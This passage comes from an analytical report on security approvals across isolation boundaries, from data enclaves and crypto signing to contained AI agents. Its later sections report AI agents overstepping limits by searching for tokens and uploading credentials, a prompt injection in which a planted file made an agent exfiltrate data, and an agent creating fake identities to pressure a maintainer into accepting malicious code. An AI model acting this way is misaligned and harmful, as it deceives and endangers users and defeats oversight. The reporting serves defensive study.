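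The charity's monitoring had not detected the listings, and an independent expert concluded that it might never have known about them without the email. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. It banned the institutions it had linked to the three listings and closed the platform to everyone on 23 April.

### From a classified email to a group chat

A person can also move information out of a protected system without transferring a file, by reading it there and typing it elsewhere.

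On the evening of 14 March 2025, the head of US Central Command emailed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the details of strikes planned for the next day against Houthi forces in Yemen. The email was marked secret. At 11:44 the next morning, Hegseth sent a message from his personal phone to a group on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The DoD Inspector General (2025), the Defense Department's internal watchdog, found that the message substantially repeated details from the email, including aircraft types and the times of strikes two to four hours away.

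The Signal group had 19 members, including the editor of The Atlantic, who reported that the president's national security adviser had invited him. Signal encrypts messages so that outsiders cannot read them in transit, but anyone in the group can read them.

Hegseth declined to be interviewed but said in a written statement that his position gives him the authority to decide what is classified. He said he had written an "unclassified summary" for the group using "non-specific general details" that were either not classified or safe to declassify.

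The Inspector General accepted that Hegseth had this authority, but concluded that he had broken a separate department rule and that doing so risked harm to personnel and to the mission. The rule prohibits staff from conducting official business on personal devices and from sending non-public information through unapproved apps. According to the Washington Examiner's *Official Signalgate review is mixed bag for Hegseth*, Hegseth and several Pentagon officials still maintained that the review had exonerated him.

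The disagreement is partly about what the sender was vouching for. Hegseth's defence concerns the content of the message, which he had the authority to judge. The rule also covers the route and so, indirectly, who receives the message. Judging that information is safe to share with 18 colleagues does little to protect it if one of the 18 is actually a journalist. Official systems can restrict who joins a conversation, whereas a private group relies on its members to notice anyone who shouldn't be there.

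Slow official equipment is unlikely to explain Hegseth's use of Signal. He was at home in a secure room set up for classified conversations, with a communications aide whose job includes giving the Secretary immediate access to senior officials over classified and unclassified systems. News From The States reported that eight officials told investigators he had created several Signal groups in which he and others allegedly discussed official business. If they are right, using Signal may have become a habit that continued after the inconvenience that started it had ended.

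### What the remedies cost

Four remedies could reduce these failures, and each of them makes some legitimate work slower or more expensive.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Faster official routes | Borrowed accounts and private apps | More staff and equipment; hurried approvals if the organisation cuts checks to save time |
| Automatic first checks | Records disguised as results; data mixed in with code | False alarms delay honest researchers; UK Biobank budgeted about £2 million for the decision software |
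| Two checkers | A disclosure that one person overlooks | Up to twice the checking time, or about 160 people at UK Biobank |
| No downloads | Bulk export of records | Researchers can do the analysis but cannot take their results away to publish |

#### Faster routes

An enclave can start by measuring how long new team members wait for an account, since long waits encourage them to borrow a colleague's. UK Biobank has not suggested that delays caused the borrowing in its cases, and a faster process would not deter someone who intends to sell data. But faster access would make account sharing less common, and the remaining cases would stand out in the sign-in records. The Signal case illustrates that a fast official route may also need enforcement before people give up a familiar alternative.

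#### A second checker

Laboratory results on second checkers are mixed, so adding one is hard to justify if both people read the same file in the same way. It makes more sense to give them different jobs. One can look for small counts in the table while the other compares it with earlier releases, which is the only way to notice differencing. An enclave could also reserve the second check for unusual files, such as trained AI models.

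#### No downloads

UK Biobank's closure of its platform illustrates how a complete block can disrupt research. The charity notified 28,582 researchers by email, and the shutdown stopped analyses that were still running. Researchers reported that it threatened thesis deadlines, conference submissions and funding milestones.

UK Biobank expected to reopen its platform in early May. It planned a strict limit on the size of exported files, with daily monitoring, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. A size limit is easy to apply and would stop the largest exports, but it would also block large legitimate results and let through small files of individual records. UK Biobank then decided to keep the platform closed until it had stronger controls.

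The next target was September. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, told researchers that they would not be able to download anything at first. Manual checking with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and the charity aimed to introduce automatic checking by early 2027. He extended every project by six months to compensate. Caixin reported in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) that on 22 October the charity was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that supply its health records. By December, a staged reopening was on the agenda for a users' meeting, according to the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*.

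One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre warned that treating every researcher as a risk would "throttle the science", but thought UK Biobank's report had struck the right balance. Losing access for months was a large burden on thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Much of that burden arose because the charity had to build output checking after the incident, when it could no longer keep the platform open during the work.

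Blocking downloads also doesn't stop a researcher from reading a record on a screen and writing it down, which is the route that Hegseth's message took. A block therefore limits how much data leaves but cannot protect one well-known participant. Only restricting what researchers can see, as OpenSAFELY does, addresses that risk, but it makes it harder to explore the data and deal with unexpected errors in it.

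While an enclave has few staff to check results manually, it has to decide whose results to check first. Simple tables with large counts are a good place to start, since a checker can clear many of them in the time one complicated file takes. The enclave should publish the expected wait for each type of output, so that a student with a thesis deadline can plan a simpler table instead of looking for another way to get the results out.

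## Approving actions from a separate device

Someone who approves a payment or a sign-in may see only one line of text and a button, whereas a results checker in a research enclave can read the file being released. Organisations often put the approval button on a second device, such as the person's phone, because an attacker may control the computer that sent the request. If the request and the approval happen on the same laptop, malicious software there can change what the person reads and may also press the button. With a separate phone, the attacker must also compromise the phone or deceive its owner.

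An offline signing device offers stronger protection. It signs only when its owner confirms on the device itself, and an attacker who takes over the owner's laptop can send the device requests but cannot copy its key.

Both arrangements work only if the owner can see what they are approving and the approval covers nothing else. A *trusted display* is a description of the pending action produced by software that the requester cannot alter. *Action binding* ties an approval to one exact action, so the approval is void if anything changes.

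### The Bybit theft, February 2025

The Dubai-based cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a *cold wallet*, whose private keys stay offline. Staff regularly moved some of it to a *hot wallet*, which is online. No single person could make such a transfer. According to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve the transfer planned for 21 February 2025. They used free browser-based software from a company called Safe. The software describes each transaction and collects the signatures.

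Zhou approved what looked like a routine transfer. Half an hour later, his chief financial officer phoned to say the ether was gone.

Bybit (2025) announced the same day that the attack had "masked the signing interface" and altered the logic of the *smart contract*, the program on the Ethereum network that controls the wallet. Its first public post, quoted in Kitco News' *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025), said that the screen displayed the correct address. By signing, the executives gave control of the wallet to the attackers, who took more than 400,000 ether and related tokens. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blames North Korea and puts the loss at about $1.5 billion.

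A week later, the team that runs the software reported that the attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and used it to propose a disguised transaction (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025). Outside researchers found no flaw in Safe's smart contracts or source code. Bybit reported that two security firms had found no sign of a break-in to Bybit's systems.

The isolation did protect the keys. None of these statements mentions a stolen key, so the attackers apparently could not sign anything themselves and needed the executives to do it. Bybit's other cold wallets were unaffected. But protecting the keys did not ensure that the executives were signing the transaction they intended. Action binding did not help either, because each signature was valid for exactly the transaction that went through, and the executives had read a description of a different one.

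Requiring three signatures added little protection because all three people relied on the same altered website. Before the theft, many in the industry regarded cold wallets and multiple signatures as among the safest ways to hold cryptocurrency, according to *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. These measures guard well against a stolen key or a lone dishonest employee, but they don't give honest signers an independent description of what they are signing.

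The mistake was also very hard to reverse. By August 2026, Bybit had recovered about $48.4 million, roughly 3% of the loss, and exchanges and other companies had frozen another $30.5 million (Bybit, 2026).

### Approving what one cannot read

*Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, cites Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, which helped trace the money, as saying that the executives approved the transaction without checking its full details on their signing devices. But an expert quoted by The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, said that such devices "don't show the signed action but just the signature hash", a fingerprint of the transaction that looks like a string of random characters.

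Both accounts may be right. A signer can use a hash to check a transaction, but only by separately computing what the hash should be. Someone who only reads the hash on the device learns nothing about where the money is going. The crossing therefore passes the vouching test only for signers who have the right tool and know they need it.

*Multisig SOP*, a published checklist for people who share control of an Ethereum wallet, gives an idea of the work involved. Each signer has to:

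- decode the instructions in the transaction and check them
- run a simulation to see what the transaction would do
- calculate three hashes with a separate tool
- check the destination, the amount and the type of instruction, since one type can hand over control of the wallet
- compare every field with what the signing device displays

If this takes each signer ten minutes per transfer, three signers who make five transfers a week spend a total of two and a half hours a week on it. That is little time to spend protecting $1.5 billion. But the calculation has to happen on a computer that the attacker does not control, and the signers have to keep doing it after hundreds of transfers in which everything matched. The research on rare threats suggests that some of them would stop.

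A better design would have the device decode the transaction and show "Send 30,000 ether to the hot wallet" or "Replace the program that controls this wallet". Most people would notice the difference. Blockworks' *Bybit attack shows ‘fundamental’ need for institutional-grade security* reports that Ledger, which makes signing devices, argued after the theft that the industry "can't keep signing blind cheques". Ledger is right, although it sells products that address the problem. Safe itself called the difficulty of verifying transactions a challenge for the whole Ethereum ecosystem and promised to lead work on it.

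A fixed rule could take some of the burden off the signers. Routine top-ups never need to change the program that controls a wallet, so the wallet could reject any such change unless the company had announced it days earlier through a separate procedure. Bybit already had software that looks for unusual behaviour, but Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point told Communications of the ACM that a transaction approved through deception may look normal to such systems.

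### How European law ties an approval to a payment

Bank customers face the same problem, and European law had addressed it years before the Bybit theft. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers electronic payments that use multi-factor authentication, which produces an authentication code. The customer's app may send this code without ever displaying it. Article 5 of the regulation sets four requirements, known together as *dynamic linking*:

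1. The payer knows the amount and the payee.
2. The code is specific to that amount and payee.
3. The code the bank accepts matches the amount and payee that the payer originally agreed to.
4. Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

The bank must also protect the amount, the payee and the information it shows the payer from tampering at every stage, which amounts to requiring a trusted display. Under Article 4, the bank may accept each code only once.

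#### A payment that changes after approval

Suppose an office manager owes a roofing company €4,800. She enters the payment on her laptop, and her bank sends the details to an app on her phone, which shows the amount and the roofer's account. When she approves, the app calculates

*code* = MAC(*key*; amount, payee, payment number).

A MAC, or *message authentication code*, is a short value that only someone with the secret key can calculate and that changes unpredictably if any input changes. The regulation lets the bank choose the method, and this is one option.

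Malicious software on the laptop now replaces the roofer's account with an attacker's. The bank recalculates the code from the payment it has received, gets a different result and refuses to pay. If the codes have six digits, the old code has a one-in-a-million chance of matching. The regulation requires the bank to block the customer after at most five failed attempts in a row, so five random guesses have a one-in-200,000 chance of success.

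The protection depends on when the change happens.

| When the attacker's account replaces the roofer's | What the phone shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After she approves | The roofer's account | The code does not match, and the bank refuses |
| After she enters the payment but before she approves | The attacker's account | The payment stops only if she notices |
| Before she enters anything, on a forged invoice | The attacker's account, matching the invoice | The payment goes through |

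In the second case, a trusted display can protect the office manager, but only if she compares the account on the phone with the one on the invoice. Few people recognise an account number, so a name is easier to check. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the name a customer enters with the account holder's name before they send a euro transfer (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). This check can also help with the forged invoice, because the attacker's account is probably not in the roofer's name.

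#### What dynamic linking leaves out

The regulation allows customers to make and approve a dynamically linked payment on the same phone, as long as the bank keeps the software for each apart and can detect tampering. The European Banking Authority's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* allows a code that contains no part of the account number, if the bank still meets all four requirements. In another answer, the European Banking Authority confirms that the payer's device does not have to calculate the code. A bank can therefore do all the binding on its own computers, which helps customers with old phones but means that a compliant payment may not involve a second device.

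Text messages make a poor trusted display. Someone who submitted a question to the European Banking Authority pointed out that the text-message standard does not protect messages from interception or alteration. The authority replied in *Usage of SMS for dynamic linking* that a bank must protect any payment details it sends by text. That duty does not apply to a message containing only a one-time password. The bank must still tell the customer the amount and payee somewhere, but the rule gives it a reason to leave them out of the message, where the customer would be most likely to read them.

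Large batches of payments are harder to check. A company that pays 3,000 employees can approve the whole payroll with one code, which the regulation ties to the total and to the list of payees. The European Banking Authority received a question about how this could work with thousands of account numbers. A computer can calculate a code from a list of any length, but nobody can check 3,000 account numbers on a phone. If an attacker replaces one employee's account before the approval, the total stays the same and the code is valid. It would help to show only the accounts that have changed since last month, according to the bank's own records. If there were four, a payroll manager could telephone those employees to confirm the changes.

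#### When the payer is deceived about the purpose

A customer may also read and understand the correct amount and payee, then approve the payment because a caller claiming to be from the bank has told them their money is in danger. The display and the binding work as designed, but the caller has deceived the customer about the reason for the payment.

A new EU regulation would shift some of the cost of this fraud to banks. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the text on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). Parliament is due to hold its final vote on 14 December, and The Portugal Brief expects most of the rules to apply 21 months after they enter into force. A bank would have to refund a customer deceived by someone posing as that bank, unless it had good reason to suspect the customer of fraud or gross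 negligence. Customers who pay a stranger posing as a relative or a police officer would not qualify for a refund.

The regulation also lets customers cap their own payments. If a customer raises the cap by phone or in an app, the new limit takes effect after four hours by default. The delay gives a frightened customer time to call somebody, so the fraud can still be recognised after the fraudster's call ends.

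### Repeated requests and number matching

Sign-in requests on a phone often show less information than payment requests do. Many apps used to show little more than "Approve sign-in?" with yes and no options, so an attacker who had someone's password could keep trying to sign in, sending another request to that person's phone each time.

This happened at the ride-hailing company Uber in September 2022. According to Uber, the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password after malware infected the contractor's personal device. The attacker tried repeatedly to sign in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The requests kept the attacker out until the contractor accepted one. The attacker then got into several other employees' accounts and used them to reach internal tools.

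The contractor's phone was a separate device, and nothing in Uber's account suggests that the attacker controlled it. But the attacker lost nothing by sending another request, and the contractor had to refuse every one. Microsoft reported in 2022 that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If every request had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed about 18% of the time, since 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18. Real requests are not independent, because some people would refuse all 20 and others would become more likely to give in as the requests continued.

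*Number matching* is the usual response. The sign-in page displays a number, typically two digits, which the user must type into the phone to approve. Microsoft made this compulsory for approval requests in its Authenticator app in 2023. Someone who did not start the sign-in cannot see the number and would have to guess, with about a one in 100 chance of being right. In a company of 10,000 people, a single request to each would produce about 100 approvals at Microsoft's 1% rate. With number matching, it would produce about one, even if all 100 of them guessed.

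That estimate covers only people who approve without thinking. Number matching does not protect someone who believes they are helping a colleague, because the attacker can see the number and tell it to them. News reports at the time of the Uber breach quoted a person who claimed to be the attacker and said they had also posed as IT staff when contacting the contractor. If that is true, number matching alone might not have kept the attacker out. A user who enters their password on a fake sign-in page is also exposed, because the page can display the genuine number.

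| Mistake | Does number matching prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Tapping "yes" by accident or out of habit | Yes, almost always |
| Accepting a request to make the others stop | Yes, unless somebody supplies the number |
| Typing a number that a caller or a message provides | No |
| Typing a number from a fake sign-in page | No |

There seems to be no public randomised comparison of number matching with simple approval, so its effect on actual break-ins is uncertain. Given how number matching works, it very likely greatly reduces careless approvals. It may also lead attackers to contact people directly, which takes more effort per victim but works on careful people too. Passkeys stop more of these attacks because they do not work on a fake page.

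Number matching also doesn't stop unwanted requests from arriving. A service can limit how many it sends in an hour and let the user report a request as well as decline it. If the service sends requests only after someone enters the correct password, as happened at Uber, even one unexpected request is a sign that somebody else knows the password. The help desk should have the password changed as soon as a user reports such a request.

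### Four separate properties

Suppliers often call a product secure because approval happens "on a separate device". A reviewer should ask about each of four properties separately, since a design can have any one without the others.

| Property | A design that has it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate device | A manager's phone, free of malicious software, shows "Approve request?" and nothing more | The manager approves an attacker's request, thinking it is a colleague's |
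| Trusted display | A banking app correctly shows "€900 to Novak Garage", but the bank treats a "yes" as valid for any payment in the next five minutes | Malicious software on the laptop sends a different payment within the five minutes |
| Action binding | A program on the user's laptop signs one exact transaction, but another program there wrote the description | Malicious software changes the description, and the user signs the wrong transaction |
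| Single use | A bank sends a code that works once, for whichever payment arrives first | An attacker who obtains the code uses it before the customer does |

Action binding does not by itself make an approval single-use. An approval for exactly €900 to a specific garage would still be valid if somebody submitted the same payment again. The payment number in the office manager's code prevents this, as long as the bank keeps a record of the numbers it has accepted.

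A reviewer can test most of this in an afternoon on a practice system. To test action binding, the reviewer can approve a payment, change one digit of the amount and check that the system refuses it. The reviewer can then submit an unchanged approval twice, and the second submission should fail. To test the display, the reviewer can alter the description on the requesting computer and see whether the approval screen repeats the false version. If it does, the person holding the second device sees only the requester's description and has nothing to compare it with.

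Fixing the display usually takes the most work of the four, because somebody has to write software that turns each type of action into a sentence people can understand. It makes sense to start with irreversible actions, and to block any that the device cannot yet describe. Blocking them will occasionally delay a legitimate transfer until an engineer can examine it.

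## Where contained AI agents hand work to people

A bank handles only a few kinds of payment, so it can describe each one clearly on an approval screen. An AI coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands, may write a command that nobody has seen before. If the agent works in a sandbox, some of its commands will fail, and it will have to ask a person to approve, supply or do something.

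### One bug fix, five handovers

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why her company's invoices show the wrong due date. The agent runs on a rented machine in a data centre, in a sandbox that lets it change the invoicing program but blocks the internet. Before the job is done, she has helped it across the boundary five times:

1. The agent's software needs access to her account, but the machine has no browser. It displays a code, which she enters on her laptop.
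2. The program needs a date library that the agent cannot download. A *permission prompt*, a request for a person to allow an action before it runs, asks her to allow one connection.
3. The tests need the database password, so she pastes it into the conversation.
4. A customer has complained about one particular invoice. She copies the customer's file into the agent's folder.
5. The corrected program has to go onto a live server that the agent cannot reach. The agent gives her a command and asks her to run it.

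| Handover | What she vouches for | What she can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in code | Origin: the code comes from the machine she is setting up | The code on that machine's screen |
| Permission prompt | Purpose: the connection fetches the library and does nothing else | The text of the command, if she understands it |
| Password | Destination: only the tests will use it | Nothing, at the moment she pastes it |
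| Customer's file | Content: it holds an invoice and no instructions to the agent | The part of the file she can see |
| Requested command | Purpose: it installs the fix and does nothing else | The text of the command, if she understands it |

Only the sign-in code passes the vouching test comfortably, because she started the sign-in herself a moment earlier. The requested command is the riskiest, because it runs outside the sandbox with all her access. Current products include all these handovers.

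### Sign-in codes for machines without a browser

Amazon's coding tool Kiro uses device codes when a developer signs in with an Amazon account on a remote machine. Kiro's *Authentication methods* explains that such a machine cannot open a browser and that the code needs no further setup. To sign in with a Google or GitHub account, the developer must first build an encrypted tunnel between the two machines, and the page lists four ways the tunnel can fail. Device codes are therefore the easiest option for the developer, although Kasselman and colleagues rank them last for safety among the cross-device methods they compare.

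GitHub's Copilot command-line tool also has a device code login, according to *Command-line commands*. For automated work, it accepts an access token that someone has stored in the machine's settings. If the machine has no secure place for credentials, the tool saves the login token in a plain text file.

Developers sometimes ask for more manual crossings of this kind. *Feature Request*, a post by prescod on the forum of the password manager 1Password, describes agents stuck in remote environments because the software needs a password or fingerprint that nobody there can provide. The developer wanted a login like GitHub's, and did not want to give an autonomous agent a long-lived token. One post doesn't show how common the problem is, but the developer's reasoning is sound, because a code that a person carries once can be safer than a long-lived token that the agent keeps.

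### Passwords for browser agents

A browser agent clicks and types on websites for its user, so it soon reaches a login page. ChatGPT agent pauses there and asks the user to take control of its virtual browser. OpenAI says the product takes no screenshots while the user is in control, which helps protect the password. OpenAI also advises people not to type passwords in messages to the agent.

The technology site Notebookcheck reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's cloud browser, which previously refused to sign in anywhere, now stops at a login page and shows the user a form for the username, password and any two-factor code. Before the form appears, a separate AI model checks where the data is going and whether the page looks like phishing. The user can also inspect the address.

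According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent may ask the user to take over to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. The user can let Google's password manager sign in without sharing the password with Gemini. But if the task runs in a remote browser, Google says it stops at a sign-in until the user takes over.

These designs make it less likely that the AI model sees the password, but the user still has to judge where the password is going. A user who takes over from an agent arrives in the middle of a task, on a page that the agent chose, perhaps by following a link in an email, and may not know how the agent got there, as they would if they had typed their bank's address themselves. OpenAI's address preview lets the user check the page's address, as long as they know the right one.

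The agent also keeps working in the signed-in account after the user hands back control, and it doesn't need the password to send a message or change a setting. By signing in, the user lets the agent act in their name, though they may think of the handover as just typing a password.

### Secrets, files and packages for coding agents

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, removes some handovers by completing setup work before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a setup phase in the cloud version that uses internet access to install the packages the developer has listed. The agent then works offline by default. Setup can also use passwords and other secrets that the developer has configured, but the system deletes them before the agent starts.

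This would spare the invoice developer the permission prompt for the date library, but if the agent's tests later need the database password, she might still paste it into the conversation, where the automatic deletion does not apply.

An agent that fails to sign in may look for a way around the problem instead of asking for help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal log of misbehaviour by its coding agent, Claude Code. In one, after a sign-in error, an agent searched the machine's settings and configuration files for other access tokens without asking. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes such incidents to the agent being overeager to finish the user's task. A developer who leaves a secret within the agent's reach may be approving uses they never considered.

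Files can also carry *prompt injection*, instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw that an outside researcher reported in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions to send other files to an attacker's account, and the agent followed them. The data left through Anthropic's online service, which the sandbox had to allow for the product to work. Anthropic has closed that route, but a user who copies a stranger's document into an agent's folder may still be giving the agent instructions that the user has not seen.

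When someone opens a project, Claude Code asks the broader question of whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project's code run before the user had answered. It fixed them by making the software wait for the answer. Even when the question comes in time, it is hard to answer, because developers often download a project to find out what is in it.

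A reviewer also needs to know which parts of an agent a sandbox covers. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts the commands the agent runs, but Anthropic says the agent's file-editing tools and connections to other services still run directly on the user's computer. Putting the whole program in a container or virtual machine restricts those too.

### How many products rely on people

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined the public documentation of 21 agent products in use as of April 2026 and sorted the protections into five kinds.

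| Protection | What the person does | Products that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope settings | Chooses which folders, services and networks the agent can reach | 16 |
| Runtime approval | Allows or refuses individual actions | 15 |
| Policies | Writes rules for what the agent may do | 14 |
| Trust labels | Marks which sources of data the agent can rely on | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | Nothing; software compares each action with the original request | 0 |

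All 21 products keep a person involved in some way. The researchers argue that this is unavoidable, mainly because users' requests are incomplete. "Fix this bug" does not specify whether the agent may restart a live server, and a more capable model cannot recover a preference the user never expressed. They add that the same malicious text may mislead both an AI model and another model checking its actions. A rule such as "read only this folder", by contrast, comes directly from the user, and ordinary software can enforce it exactly.

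They also treat the agreement among 21 products as evidence that human involvement works better than automation, which is the weakest part of their case. A company might add approval prompts because they are quick to build or make the user responsible for the result. The counts record which features exist but don't measure how well they work.

Products have also changed since April. In August 2026, Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for many Claude Code users. In this mode, an AI classifier replaces most permission prompts. It checks whether the user authorised each action, which is close to the intent anchoring that Wang and colleagues did not find in any product. OpenAI offers a similar option, Auto-review, but Codex still sends approval requests to the user by default.

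The argument about missing information has held up better. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had let through, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without mentioning overwriting the project's history.

Wang and colleagues are just as critical of how products involve people now. They estimate that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of approval prompts, and describe users turning into "OK-button machines". People then click "always allow", which permanently widens the agent's access unless the product offers a way to narrow it again. Only two of the products did. The researchers did not study users, so their account of fatigue relies on other people's work, but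 Anthropic's figures support it.

### What users do with permission prompts

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a more recent figure of 97%. These rates don't prove that people are careless. If 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, a careful person will approve 97 of them, and Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably routine.

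Other behaviour suggests that many users no longer want to make these decisions. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Yet users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. A plan is written in ordinary language, is presented once and concerns something the developer cares about. People are evidently reading the plans, though they may reject them because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger.

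#### An experiment with a dangerous command

Anthropic then tested directly whether people notice a bad request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier.

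The published totals are enough to work out how often the testers and the classifier agreed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, testers refused only six, or about 5%. Asking a tired user to check everything the classifier allowed would therefore have added very little.

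The real catch rate for developers is probably higher than 13.6%. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a mistake could not damage their own code, and some may have assumed nothing there mattered. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product that came out ahead. Still, a company's staff would need a catch rate several times higher than the testers' for permission prompts to be a strong defence.

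In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review for important infrastructure.

#### Fewer prompts, longer gaps

Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could work freely inside the boundary and had to ask only to act outside it.

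In the experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Having fewer prompts should keep the refusal rate nearer 17%. But even early in a session, testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. The rest must come from something else, such as trust in the agent or difficulty understanding the command.

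Auto mode reduces interruptions further. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The few remaining prompts then come from sessions in which the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent's actions as dangerous. The earlier false-alarm calculation suggests that these prompts deserve more attention, because they are more likely to involve a real problem. But the user may have been away for an hour and have to work out what the agent has been doing.

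### Commands that people run themselves

The requested command has a precedent in *ClickFix*, a type of attack on web users that security companies began describing in 2024. A browser does not let a web page run programs on the visitor's computer. In a ClickFix attack, the page claims that something needs fixing and asks the visitor to run a command. The browser's isolation works as intended, because the visitor carries the command across the boundary.

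Like the web page, an agent in a sandbox can't act outside its boundary, but it can ask a person to. A developer may have more reason to trust the agent than an unfamiliar page, having spent all morning running commands it suggested with good results. A harmful request from the agent, whether it comes from a mistake or from hidden instructions in a file, would therefore probably stand out less.

Some products make these requests routine. Anthropic's classifier will never approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or secrets to an outside service. Anthropic explains that a user who wants one of them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. GitHub's Copilot tool lets users bypass the agent and run a command directly on their own machine by typing an exclamation mark before it. Both features are reasonable, since developers have legitimate reasons to do these things.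 But they leave one person to decide alone whether to take an action that the software blocks as too dangerous for the agent.

An employee can also carry text the other way, from a stranger to an agent. In February 2026, in an exercise inside Anthropic, a researcher emailed a colleague a set of instructions for Claude Code and asked them to run it. The instructions looked like ordinary work, but one step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran them. When the researchers repeated the instructions 25 times, Claude carried out the theft 24 times.

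The figure of 24 out of 25 measures how reliably the agent obeyed. Only one employee was deceived, so the exercise doesn't show how often people would be. It does show a gap in the software's defences, because Anthropic's safeguards look for actions the user didn't ask for, and here the user had entered the request. The company concluded that only fixed limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have stopped the attack.

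### The agent that pressured a maintainer

In July 2026, during a hacking exercise on a simulated network, an AI agent tried to deceive a person guarding a boundary. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions targeting real people and organisations on the live internet.

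In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. Anyone can propose a change, but a maintainer has to accept it. The agent created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer for approval, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent people messages and files to try to persuade them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. Like ClickFix, this relied on someone else to run the command. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

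The 10 runs do not establish a general rate of 8%, because nine of them came from the 43 runs with Mythos 5, which also accounted for 17 of the actions. The runs were not independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and a faulty task description sometimes led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. However, some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions, and nobody had told any of the agents to deceive people. AISI is also unsure to what extent the agent thought the situation was fictional.

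The incident provides little evidence about the weaknesses that isolation creates. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the agent didn't need anyone to carry code across AISI's boundary, and none of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox. The maintainer was guarding the project's own boundary, which would have existed however AISI contained its agents.

The incident shows that an agent may target a human gatekeeper without being told to, and that a gatekeeper who can read the code can stop it. The maintainer could examine the proposed change for as long as necessary. A member of the public who also suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. Even with these advantages, AISI considered the margin between failure and success narrow in several cases, because it depended on people's vigilance. Someone who has to approve a command they don't understand,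 while a task is on hold, is in a much weaker position than the maintainer was.

### Agents and their own operators

AISI and Anthropic describe no incident in which a contained agent deceived its own operator into carrying something across the boundary. Such a case would match the problem of isolation more closely than the ones they report, because AISI's agent targeted outsiders and in Anthropic's email exercise a human researcher did the deceiving. Both organisations were reporting their own experience rather than searching for such cases, so their reports are only weak evidence that none has occurred.

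In the incidents from Anthropic's log, the agents bypassed the operator. One searched for other credentials, and another repeated a failed software release with its safety check switched off. Agents don't need to persuade anyone when they have workarounds like these. Tighter sandboxes block the workarounds, which could make requests to the operator more important, though no one has observed this in these incidents.

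Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before the classifier sees an action so that, in Anthropic's words, the agent "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". A person at the keyboard normally does read those explanations, and may have little else to judge the action by.

A real case could also be hard to recognise, because the log may show only that the operator allowed a harmful command. The log would look the same if the agent had misdescribed the command by mistake.

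## Designing AI containment with fewer risky manual steps

An operator who has to judge an unfamiliar command in the middle of a task is badly placed to do it, and a clearer screen helps only so much. It is safer to design the system so that the request never comes up. The Internet Engineering Task Force's guide to cross-device sign-in advises designers to rely less on the user's decision, to inform it better and to make recovery possible. For a contained AI agent, the same approach leads to four decisions, in this order:

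1. Remove the crossing if the work can go ahead without it.
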